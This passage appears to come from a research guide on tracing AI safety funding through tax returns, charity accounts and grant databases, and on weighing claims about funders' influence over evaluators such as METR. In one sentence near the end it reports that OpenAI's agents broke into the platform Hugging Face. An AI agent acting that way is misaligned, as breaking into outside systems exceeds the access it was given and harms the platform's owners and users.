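Unlike a US public charity's return, these accounts also list a donor. Open Philanthropy gave £7,076,993, or 63% of donations and grants. The charity disclosed this because one of its trustees works for Open Philanthropy, and British rules require charities to report such connections. It did not name its other donors.

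That figure needs adjusting before it can be matched with a US return, because the accounts record income when the charity becomes entitled to it, while Good Ventures' grant list records cash. Open Philanthropy owed the charity £1,823,031 at the start of the year and nothing at the end, so the cash received was about £8.9 million. That amount, converted to dollars, is the one to compare with the payments in Good Ventures' return for the same twelve months.

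The accounts also show that the charity received £1,071,421 from its American affiliate and sent the affiliate £1,750,000. The affiliate's Schedule F would include its payment to the British charity without naming the recipient. Both transfers count as pass-through payments.

The British accounts combine the Long-Term Future Fund with the charity's funds for global poverty, animal welfare and the effective altruism community, which together spent £2.6 million, so a reader still can't tell how much went to AI safety.

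The charity's income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year that the Centre for the Governance of AI, 80,000 Hours and two other projects became independent. The fall does not necessarily mean that donors gave less, because they could have kept supporting those projects through their new organisations. The charity expects to close after its remaining projects leave, so anyone following this money will need the accounts of several successors.

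### How much is missing

No source here supports even a range for all the AI safety money that US charity returns leave out. The Initiative Committee's AI grants, which reflect only one donor using one route, suggest a minimum of about $10 million for 2024, if SFC paid them as the fund describes.

The $48 million in campaign spending is larger, but it covers a whole election cycle and pays for something quite different from research. Some of it may also have passed through advocacy groups whose grants are already on public returns. The sum of the two figures would therefore have no clear meaning. There isn't even a partial total for AI companies' outside contracts and private investments in safety firms.

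## Comparing the filings with a funder's own grant database

A grant database usually records a funder's decision to give money, while a tax return records the payments, so the two can differ even when both are correct. In the year to June 2023, for example, the Good Ventures Foundation paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $6,020,919 for research on trends in AI and computing. The database entry for this research lists $13,277,348 because it covers a four-year award.

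Comparing the filings with a funder's database can show whether the funder paid what it announced and whether it made grants it never published. But most mismatches have ordinary causes, so it helps to know those first.

### Why two correct lists differ

| Cause | How it looks | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Award lasting several years | One large award, several smaller payments | Returns for every year of the award |
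| Award near the end of the fiscal year | Award in June, no payment by the end of the month | The next return |
| Award in a foreign currency | Dollar amounts that don't quite agree | Exchange rates when the funder paid |
| Different names | A university or project in one list, its foundation or host in the other | Purpose and address |
| Contract | Database entry with no grant payment | The return's list of contractors |
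| Returned money | Award and payment agree, but the grantee kept less | Later returns and the grantee's accounts |
| Another payer | Award with no payment from Good Ventures | Returns of the Action Fund, Coefficient Giving Advisors and other donors |
| Grouped entry | One database entry, payments to several recipients | The sum of payments with the same purpose |

Multi-year awards are easiest to recognise when the foundation approved the award and made the first payment in the same fiscal year. The award then appears in two parts on Good Ventures' IRS return, one in the list of payments and the other in the list of future payments. The amount to look for in the database is their sum, because a search for either part alone could easily fail. For example, Northeastern University received $355,870 for a project on controlling AI through interpretability, with another $244,130 still to come,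 for a total of $600,000. The two entries for AI policy work at the Center for a New American Security add up to $4,816,710.

This doesn't work for the award to MIT for research on computing trends. Good Ventures probably approved it before July 2022, so the return lists no future payment for it.

Exchange rates can make it harder to match a grant to a payment in the filings. Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis* lists a March 2022 award of €390,528, then worth about $444,000, to a German think tank for reports on AI talent and the microchip supply chain. The return for the following fiscal year lists a payment of $100,961 for the same subject. A quarter of the award would have been about $111,000 at the original exchange rate. But if Good Ventures paid a quarter of the euro amount, €97,632, the payment implies a rate of about $1.03 per euro, which is plausible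 because the euro fell sharply in 2022. The actual instalments aren't public, so this is only one possible explanation.

Universities often receive grants through a separate foundation. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research* describes $80,000 for work by Professor Ben Levinstein, and the tax return lists $80,000 to the University of Illinois Foundation for a "project on AI safety and alignment". An amount this round could match by chance, but the subject and institution also agree, so these are very probably the same grant.

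Good Ventures' return may not list a contract, because the foundation has to name only its five highest-paid contractors. If Coefficient Giving's LLC signed the contract instead, the return might not include the fee at all.

Good Ventures got back $2.2 million in grants that year. If the database still lists those grants at their original amounts, its total is too high, and the tax filing doesn't show which entries to correct.

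### What Coefficient Giving withholds or delays

Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that each of its funds has its own database listing the "vast majority" of the fund's grants. In rare cases, Coefficient Giving leaves out a grant because publicity could put the grantee's safety or privacy at risk, or make the work much less effective. It is especially concerned about grantees in sensitive political or legal environments.

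Coefficient Giving usually adds a grant to its database within a few months of making it, but sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it. It combines some similar grants into a single entry. It may also list contracts, especially those with grant-like purposes, such as public research.

These are sensible reasons, but outsiders can't judge how often they apply, because the policy doesn't list how many grants were withheld or how much they were worth. A database could include the vast majority of a fund's grants and still omit a few of the largest.

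When Good Ventures pays a grant, leaving it out of the database mostly delays publicity, since the foundation still has to name the recipient on its tax return.

Until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving also wrote a short summary of most grants. For newer grants, the database may list little more than a title, a focus area and an amount.

### How to match the rows

1. **Entity.** List the legal names the grantee might use, including a host charity, a university's foundation or a branch in another country. Then work out who probably paid, since Good Ventures' return can confirm only its own payments.
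2. **Amount.** Search for the exact award. If that fails, add the payments and future payments that have the same purpose, and then add payments from different years. Halves, thirds and quarters of the award are also worth trying.
3. **Date window.** Start with the fiscal year of the award and continue until a year after the award should end. If the amount is distinctive, check the year before the award as well, because a database date can be later than the payment.
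4. **Purpose.** Compare the descriptions. This matters most when the amount is round or the recipient has several grants.

Each row then gets one of four results:

- **Matched:** the recipient, amount and purpose agree, and the dates are compatible.
- **Matched in part:** the rows appear to describe the same grant, but the payments don't add up to the full award or one detail conflicts.
- **Database only:** the returns that should include the payment are public, and it isn't there.
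- **Filing only:** the funder made a payment that doesn't correspond to any database entry found so far.

If the relevant return isn't public yet, it is too early to call a row "database only".

### The procedure applied to the year to June 2023

| Payment on Good Ventures' return | Database entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, $5,500,000 | $5,500,000, April 2023 | Matched |
| RAND, $10,500,000 | $10,500,000, October 2023 | Matched in part |
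| RAND, $10,000,000 | None identified | Filing only so far |
| RAND, $666,667 | None identified | Filing only so far |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, $11,837,990 | None identified | Filing only so far |
| MIT, $6,020,919 | $13,277,348 over four years | Matched in part |
| Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, $100,961 | €390,528, March 2022 | Matched in part |
| University of Illinois Foundation, $80,000 | $80,000 to the University of Illinois | Matched, if the award date fits |
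| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), no payment by name | No award from that year identified | Nothing to match yet |

RAND is the most complicated case, because all four payments are listed as "general support". The first is easy to match, because Good Ventures' grant *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* has the same amount and a date within the fiscal year.

Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the $10.5 million award to October 2023, more than three months after the end of the year in which the return records the payment. The October award is unlikely to be a second gift of the same size, because the next year's payments leave little room for one. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* counts $39,333,334 from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024 together. Subtracting the $26,666,667 on the 2023 return leaves $12,666,667 for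 the year to June 2024. A second $10.5 million gift would leave only $2,166,667 of that, which isn't enough to cover another gift, of $2.5 million, that Good Ventures dates to April 2024.

More likely, the return and the database describe one payment, and the database date marks a later step, such as RAND's decision on how to use the money. One of the records could also contain a mistake.

Two later gifts suggest how the RAND entries work. In June 2023, Good Ventures had approved two future payments to RAND of $2.5 million each, and its database has two gifts of that size:

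- Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, dated April 2024, has the same two uses as the $5.5 million gift.
- Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, dated May 2025, has the same four uses as the $10.5 million gift.

These look like later instalments of the two original gifts. If so, the database sometimes gives each payment its own row, as with RAND, and sometimes combines several years of payments in one row, as with MIT. An amount in the database may therefore not be a full award.

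The amounts of the other two RAND payments suggest what to search for. The $666,667 payment and a future payment of $1,333,333 add up to exactly $2 million. The $10 million payment has a future payment of the same size, so the database might have one entry for $20 million or two for $10 million each.

RAND's paid and future amounts add up to exactly $50.5 million. The $23.8 million still to be paid was a poor predictor of Good Ventures' payments to RAND the following year, which were about half that much.

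The MIT payment was 45% of the award, well above the 25% that equal annual instalments would produce. Kindora lists two more payments for the same research, of $2,156,056 and $1,652,518, probably from the year to June 2025. They may belong to a different award, since Open Philanthropy also lists a $3.6 million award to MIT from 2025. But they total $208,574 more than that award, so at least some of the money must have come from another, most likely the older one. If both payments came entirely from the older award, $3,447,855 of it remains to be found, and the return for the year to June 2024 is the first place to look.

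Horizon, which places technology experts in government, received its $11,837,990 in a single payment for general support. The amount is unusual, so searching the grant database for that exact figure should find the award if Good Ventures paid it all at once. The payment could also be the last instalment of an older, larger award, since the return lists no future payment to Horizon.

GovAI doesn't appear on the return, but it was still a project of Effective Ventures at the time. Good Ventures made two payments to the British Effective Ventures charity that year for "general support", of $5.5 million and $5.925 million, and some of this money could have reached GovAI. If a search turns up a GovAI award from that period, the next step is to compare it with these payments.

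### When a payment has no match

The "filing only" rows add up to $22.5 million, half of the $44.7 million in the table. The database entries compared here don't account for those payments, but the table doesn't show that Open Philanthropy left them out of its database. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists 2,289 grants, all available as a spreadsheet, so anyone can search the full list for Horizon and the two RAND amounts.

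If that search fails, the payment could still be part of a grouped entry or an instalment of an older award. The next steps are to check those possibilities, search each Coefficient Giving fund's database and ask the funder or grantee. If these checks also fail, it is fair to say the grant isn't published in the database.

Concealment is a much stronger accusation than omission, because it implies that the funder tried to stop people from learning about the grant. Good Ventures named Horizon and the exact amount on a public return, which is evidence against concealment. Coefficient Giving also has a stated policy of not publishing some grants, which could explain an omission. A false public denial of the grant would be a much better reason to suspect concealment.

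### The two "Responsible Innovation" awards

Similar names can produce a false match even when the amounts are identical. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes a $3,000,000 award over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group. Kindora lists a $3,000,000 payment from Good Ventures to Center for Responsible Innovation Ltd, also for general support. A reader could mistake the two recipients for one organisation that had changed its name.

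They are separate awards. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* describes another $3,000,000 over two years, for a nonprofit that works on AI policy research, education and what it calls issue promotion. The Good Ventures payment matches this second award in recipient, amount and purpose.

ARI's money seems to have come from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which both Impala and Kindora list as the payer.

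| Award | Payer | Amount in the filing data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Responsible Innovation, $3,000,000 | Good Ventures | $3,000,000 | Matched |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, $3,000,000 | Action Fund | $2,948,728 | Matched in part |

The $51,272 difference may come from present-value accounting. Both results rely on grant-search sites, so the final check is to find the two payments on the tax returns themselves.

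Private foundations owe a tax on money they spend on lobbying, which may be why the Action Fund paid the advocacy group, ARI, and Good Ventures paid the other group. Anyone who looked for ARI's award only on Good Ventures' return would wrongly label it "database only". Counting the two awards as one would cut the total from $6 million to $3 million.

The payment to the Center for Responsible Innovation also shows that "over two years" doesn't necessarily mean two payments. Good Ventures seems to have paid the full amount within one fiscal year.

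### Awards that are too recent to check

The end of a fiscal year can separate an award from its payment. In a version of Good Ventures' database whose newest entries date from June 2025, the 20 newest awards total $57.9 million. The six largest account for $53.0 million of that:

| Grantee | Award in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | $25,649,888 |
| OpenMined | $10,943,400 |
| Center for a New American Security | $8,324,325 |
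| University of California, Berkeley | $3,390,000 |
| GovAI | $2,800,000 |
| Stanford University | $1,922,145 |

None of these amounts appears in Kindora's list of large payments, which probably covers the year to June 2025. BlueDot's award is more than twice the largest payment on that list. Good Ventures probably paid most of this money after 30 June. If so, the payments belong in the next return, which may not be public until August 2027.

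The $53.0 million is large enough to distort a comparison of yearly totals. It equals 14% of the $377.4 million in charitable disbursements that ProPublica lists for Good Ventures in the year to June 2024.

Earlier awards from the same fiscal year are more useful for checking payments. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million gift from August 2024. A payment of that size would be the seventh largest on Kindora's list, but the only RAND payments listed are $2.5 million and $2 million. The $2 million payment could be one of three equal instalments of the gift, or another donor could have paid for the gift.

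GovAI's general support award from February 2025 is $2,995,207, while Kindora lists a payment of $2,500,000 to Centre for the Governance of AI Inc in New York. Good Ventures may have paid the remaining $495,207 to GovAI's British organisation, or paid it later. Kindora's list omits payments below about $1.5 million, so it wouldn't show that amount or a separate GovAI award of $441,613 for training and recruiting people in AI governance. Checking either amount requires the full return.

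### What each source adds

The most useful thing the database adds is an explanation of what the money was for. On the return, RAND's $10.5 million is for "general support". Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* puts the gift under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", names Luke Muehlhauser as the person who recommended it, and lists four uses:

- a technology policy training programme
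- RAND's graduate school
- a new centre for research on China
- a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

This is much more informative, but it also shows that the focus area is an imperfect guide. The database counts the gift as AI risk funding, although some of it paid for a graduate school and a China centre. The entry doesn't divide the $10.5 million among the four uses, so nobody can calculate an AI share from it.

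Filtering by focus area can also exclude relevant grants. Of the 20 awards from June 2025, those under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" total $29.2 million. Three more, to BlueDot, ML4Good and Successif, are under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and total $26.8 million. BlueDot mainly runs courses on AI safety, and the other two grants have "AI safety" in their titles. A search limited to the AI category would miss nearly half the AI safety money in these awards.

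Some older entries fully explain the decision. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, for example, explains why Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for a report on legalising marijuana. This grant also shows that not every RAND grant is AI funding.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy publish nearly identical descriptions of the same gifts. One site may have copied the other, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a payment took place. The tax return is a better check because the foundation prepares it from its accounts and signs it under penalty of perjury.

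A grant usually appears in the funder's database before it appears in a tax return. The return adds the cash paid, the legal recipient, the approved instalments still to come and any grants the funder chose not to publish. Either source may be enough to answer a question such as "Did Good Ventures support this group in 2023?", but only the return shows how much Good Ventures paid the group that year.

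Some funders with good grant databases have no tax return to compare them with. Inside Philanthropy praises the databases of the Ballmer Group and MacKenzie Scott's Yield Giving, but qualifies its praise for their transparency because such donors give through LLCs and donor-advised funds instead of foundations. If such a donor leaves a grant out of the database, the grant may not appear under the donor's name anywhere.

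## Adding up totals and judging claims about who funds whom

Published totals for AI safety funding range from $500 million to $5.9 billion, largely because they include different things. Anyone who makes or quotes a total has to decide what counts as AI safety, whether to include promises as well as payments, when the year starts, and how to avoid double counting money that passes through several organisations.

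### The choices behind a total

The definition can matter more than anything else. The table covers 15 recipients of Good Ventures' money in the year to June 2023, with the definition widened one step at a time.

| What counts as AI safety | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten recipients whose name or stated purpose is clearly about making AI safe | $16.7 million | $16.7 million |
| Research on AI trends at Epoch and MIT | $8.0 million | $24.7 million |
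| Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $17.9 million | $42.6 million |
| The Horizon Institute, which places technology experts in government | $11.8 million | $54.4 million |
| RAND, for general support | $26.7 million | $81.1 million |

The widest total is almost five times the narrowest, and the return has other AI grants that aren't in the table. Counting RAND alone adds $26.7 million to the total, or $50.5 million if the researcher also counts payments that Good Ventures had approved but not yet made. I would publish one total without general support for broad institutions like RAND and another with it, and name the grants that account for the difference.

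Open Philanthropy's own categories don't settle which grants count as AI safety funding. Its *Future of Life Institute* lists four general support grants from 2017 to 2020, worth $626,000, under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although AI is one of the institute's main concerns. The institute's own grants are just as hard to classify. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.5 million to an association for safe and ethical AI, which clearly counts, but also $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which may not.

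Grant totals can show different trends depending on whether they are grouped by calendar year or fiscal year. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025. They total $8.6 million in calendar year 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026, so support seems to have tripled. If the same grants are grouped by Good Ventures' fiscal year, the totals are $8.6 million, then $2.7 million, then $23.3 million, and support seems to have dropped sharply before recovering.

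Those are award dates, and the payments may have followed a different pattern. Epoch isn't on Kindora's list, which probably covers the year to June 2025, though an $8.5 million payment that spring would have been the fourth largest on it. Good Ventures may have paid later or in instalments, or another donor may have paid.

Promises and pass-throughs often distort totals together. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments from 2025. Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET. Adding the $30 million to those funders' totals would count much of it twice, and could count some of it three times because Good Ventures also funds CSET. A researcher can prevent this by marking each transfer as a first gift, a pass-through or a final payment, and by keeping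 promises out of the payments column.

### Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech-culture researcher and critic of the AI safety movement, has published several of the best-known totals. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had cited her work, in which she traces more than $1 billion to a few donors connected with effective altruism. She named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor, and Open Philanthropy objected.

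Much of that figure comes from a single item, $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, Weiss-Blatt explains that she had left this money out of her earlier totals of $500 million and $883 million. Including it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so it makes up more than half of the first revised total and 43% of the second.

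A researcher can reasonably count the $665 million as money the institute received, but it doesn't belong in a total for grants to working groups until the institute spends it or gives it away. Adding the institute's later grants to the original sum counts the same money twice.

Her map of October 2026 reaches $2.879 billion by combining four kinds of figure:

| Part of the map | Can US returns support it? | What to watch for |
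|---|---|---|
| Past grants | Yes, if a charity or foundation paid them and the return is out | Broad institutions and regrants |
| Transfers to affiliates | Yes, for US affiliates | Money that changes hands without reaching a working group |
| Recommendations | Only after a tax-exempt payer reports the payment | Conditions, matching requirements and changes of payer |
| Projected commitments for 2026 | Not yet | Forecasts that may not come true |

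Good Ventures' return for the second half of 2026 isn't due until November 2027 at the earliest, so figures for those months have to come from announcements and estimates.

Weiss-Blatt left out another $868.4 million as overlapping or uncertain, which makes the map more reliable. Including it would bring the total to $3.75 billion. But the four remaining parts are still different kinds of thing, so their sum is best read as a rough measure of money connected with the field, including money that nobody has paid yet. It isn't the amount AI safety groups have received, and comparing it with her earlier totals wouldn't show how fast the field has grown.

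### A yearly estimate for comparison

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, lists 11 funders and estimates what each gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 figure. This total covers 226 published grants from two of its funds, so it leaves out any AI safety grants that Coefficient didn't publish. It is larger than the $377.4 million that Good Ventures disbursed for all causes in the year to June 2024. Both figures can be right because the bulletin counts awards from a later period, some of which may run for several years or come from other donors.

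The $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is close to the total the fund recommended for 2025. Some of those recommendations depended on matching donations or went to causes other than AI, so AI safety groups probably received less cash than that.

The 2026 estimates are much weaker. A figure on Longview Philanthropy's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The bulletin doubles that increase to get about $350 million for the year, which assumes that the second half will match the first. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an extrapolation, from $130 million in grants announced so far.

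According to the bulletin, some money may appear in more than one row. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which has begun making its own grants. The overlaps it mentions are small next to Coefficient's $400 million, so I would trust the bulletin's order of magnitude for 2025.

The bulletin's forecast for 2026 alone equals 62% of Weiss-Blatt's total for all years. If she used similar forecasts, most of her $2.879 billion total could be money that funders hadn't paid when she published the map. To use the total as a record of past funding, a reader would first need to find and subtract any forecast money.

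### A much larger total

The conservative Bull Moose Project says a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s account of these figures and calls the account deceptive.

One quick check is to add up the charitable disbursements that ProPublica lists from Good Ventures' tax returns. From the foundation's first return to June 2024, they total $1.63 billion, including spending on malaria, animal welfare, scientific research and administrative costs. Other donors and later years would raise the total, but AI safety would still be only part of it.

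The Bull Moose figures also include a narrower total of $611 million, which, according to the *Post*, went to political candidates, advocacy groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations. That is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, and only some of it went to AI safety groups. The larger number may be a fair estimate of what these donors have spent altogether, but it is a poor estimate of their spending on AI.

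### Measuring dependence

Many people want these totals so they can argue about influence. A filing can prove that a funder paid a group. If the payment is a large share of the group's income, it also suggests that the group depends on the funder. The filing can't show that the funder controlled the group's work, why it gave, or what the group would have done without the money.

The share is simple to calculate: divide the funder's payments by the recipient's total income for the same period. The records discussed in earlier sections give these results:

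| Recipient | Funder | Period | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | 73%, if both grants arrived that year |
| Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) | Open Philanthropy | Year to June 2025 | 58% |
| Center for AI Safety | Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | 13% to 24% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | One unnamed private donor, very probably | 2020 to 2024 | 13% |
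| Longview's US charity | Founders Pledge | 2024 | Less than 6% |

A funder's share of a group's money depends on whether the total includes all income or only donations and grants. Open Philanthropy accounts for 58% of Effective Ventures' income but 63% of its donations and grants. A group that earns fees from AI companies would look more dependent on its donors if a researcher left those fees out of the total.

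Accounting can distort the share even more. Suppose a funder promises a group $9 million over three years, and the group raises $3 million a year elsewhere. If the group records the whole grant in the first year, the funder's share of its revenue is 75% that year and zero in the next two, although the funder provides 50% of its cash every year. Averaging over three years or more avoids most of this problem.

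A team can depend entirely on a funder that provides only a small share of its institution's income. RAND's income is several hundred million dollars a year, so Good Ventures' $26.7 million was less than a tenth of it. But that money could have paid for nearly all of a new AI policy centre, and the researchers there might worry about losing the funder even if RAND's president didn't.

### Policy fellows, think tanks and journalists

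Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. In December 2023 it reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

Good Ventures' return supports one part of each story, because it lists the payments to Horizon and RAND. It doesn't list Horizon's fellows or the offices where they worked, so those facts have to come from Horizon, the offices or the fellows.

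Showing influence is harder, because the grant would look the same whether a fellow persuaded a senator to support a bill or a senator who already supported it asked for a fellow who agreed. Stronger evidence would be a draft that the fellow wrote, a change in the senator's position after the fellow arrived, or a grant agreement that required particular policies. Even without such evidence, the public has good reason to know who pays people working inside government, because a donor can shape policy just by choosing which experts are available.

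Reporting on journalism grants has the same weakness. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, including grants to newsrooms. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that the center's fellowships, which have placed reporters at the *Los Angeles Times*, NBC News, Bloomberg and other outlets, buy alarming coverage.

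A cost per story can't establish that. The center may choose reporters who already worry about AI, and an editor with no ties to the center may decide what to publish. A fairer test would compare the fellows' articles with their own earlier work and with other AI coverage in the same newsroom. If the fellows' stories were consistently more alarming, it would still be unclear whether the center's choice of reporters or its training explained the difference.

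### The claim about Good Ventures' Anthropic shares

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example. Days later Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), argued that METR could not be independent:

1. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation.
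2. The shares rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and now make up most of the foundation's portfolio.
3. Good Ventures pays for much of the network that funds METR.
4. METR would therefore suffer if Anthropic failed, so it can't judge the company fairly.

The first step is plausible, but it is unconfirmed because Moskovitz and Cari Tuna haven't named the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake in 2025. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2025 should list the shares if the foundation held them directly at the end of that month. If the transfer came later, any evidence of it would be in the next return.

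The word "most" in the second step looks doubtful. Kindora lists $10.1 billion for Good Ventures, probably its assets in June 2025. If that included $500 million in Anthropic shares, the other assets were worth $9.6 billion. If the shares then rose to $7.7 billion, the portfolio would be worth $17.3 billion, and Anthropic would make up about 45% of it. Anthropic would make up more than half only if the other assets had fallen below $7.7 billion. Still, 45% in one company would be a very large financial interest.

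The third step needs figures from METR's own accounts. The grant data in earlier sections include only $184,000 to METR from Founders Pledge and $173,000 from Longview. Kindora's list of Good Ventures' large payments doesn't include METR, but it leaves out payments below about $1.5 million. METR may also have larger funders with closer ties to Good Ventures. To test the claim, a researcher would take METR's total income from its Form 990, identify as many of its funders as possible, and work out how much of those funders' money came from Good Ventures.

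Suppose Good Ventures supplied 60% of one fund's income, and that fund supplied half of METR's. A proportional split would attribute 30% of METR's income to Good Ventures. METR's true dependence on Good Ventures could be higher if the fund would close without that money, or lower if the fund could easily replace it.

Bass also argues that organisations which fund METR would fail if Anthropic did. That seems unlikely for Good Ventures itself, which had $7.9 billion in June 2024, before the reported transfer. That was enough to pay for 21 years of giving at that year's rate. If Anthropic failed, Good Ventures would have to scale back any new grants it had planned around the value of its Anthropic shares. A crash across the AI industry would hurt it more, since it has also held large stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies.

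Money that has already reached a grantee is safer still. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* includes the argument that, if the AI industry collapsed, nobody could claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, whereas grants from the Future Fund of FTX, a fraudulent crypto exchange, were clawed back.

### What the evaluators and their critics reply

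Neither METR nor Good Ventures appears to have answered Bass directly, but METR and Anthropic have both published statements relevant to the claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to count as independent, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. It also announces that a METR team has begun receiving employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments.

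That test does not directly cover shares held by a funder. METR could own no Anthropic stock and take no money from the company while one of its funders gained billions from the company's success. Whether that counts as dependence is partly a matter of judgement, and the proportion of METR's income that comes from the funder should weigh heavily.

METR has disclosed other connections. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

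I find this case stronger than Bass's because it rests on METR's own disclosure and the terms of its access, and would still hold if Good Ventures sold its Anthropic shares.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's questions about the methods behind Anthropic's risk reports. This public criticism is some evidence against the claim that METR simply protects the company, but it doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as on which risks METR chooses to examine.

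A similar question arises with SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which the article counts as a sign that its ratings aren't simply friendly. The article still objects to these ties, however critical the ratings are, and adds that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Publishing one would make the ties easier to judge but wouldn't remove them.

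The most direct financial tie between Anthropic and one of its evaluators is with the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Because Accenture is not a charity, someone who searched only charity returns would miss this tie and find only the more distant one through Good Ventures.

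### When a whole field shares an interest

Some critics worry more about the field as a whole than about any one evaluator, because its funding rises and falls with the companies it studies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points to Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public as planned.

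*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a careful version of the argument that donors from Anthropic may make similar choices even if nobody coordinates them, because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company's success. The post also takes seriously the main objections, which are that drug company employees give to groups that criticise drug companies, and that governments and foundations such as MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund work on AI.

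People can test this version of the concern. If it is right, groups that criticise Anthropic or want to halt AI development should receive less from these donors than otherwise similar groups, and a group's funding should change after its position does. The returns list many of the payments needed for this comparison, but no filing records a donor's refusal to fund a group, so a researcher would also need records of who applied and was turned down.
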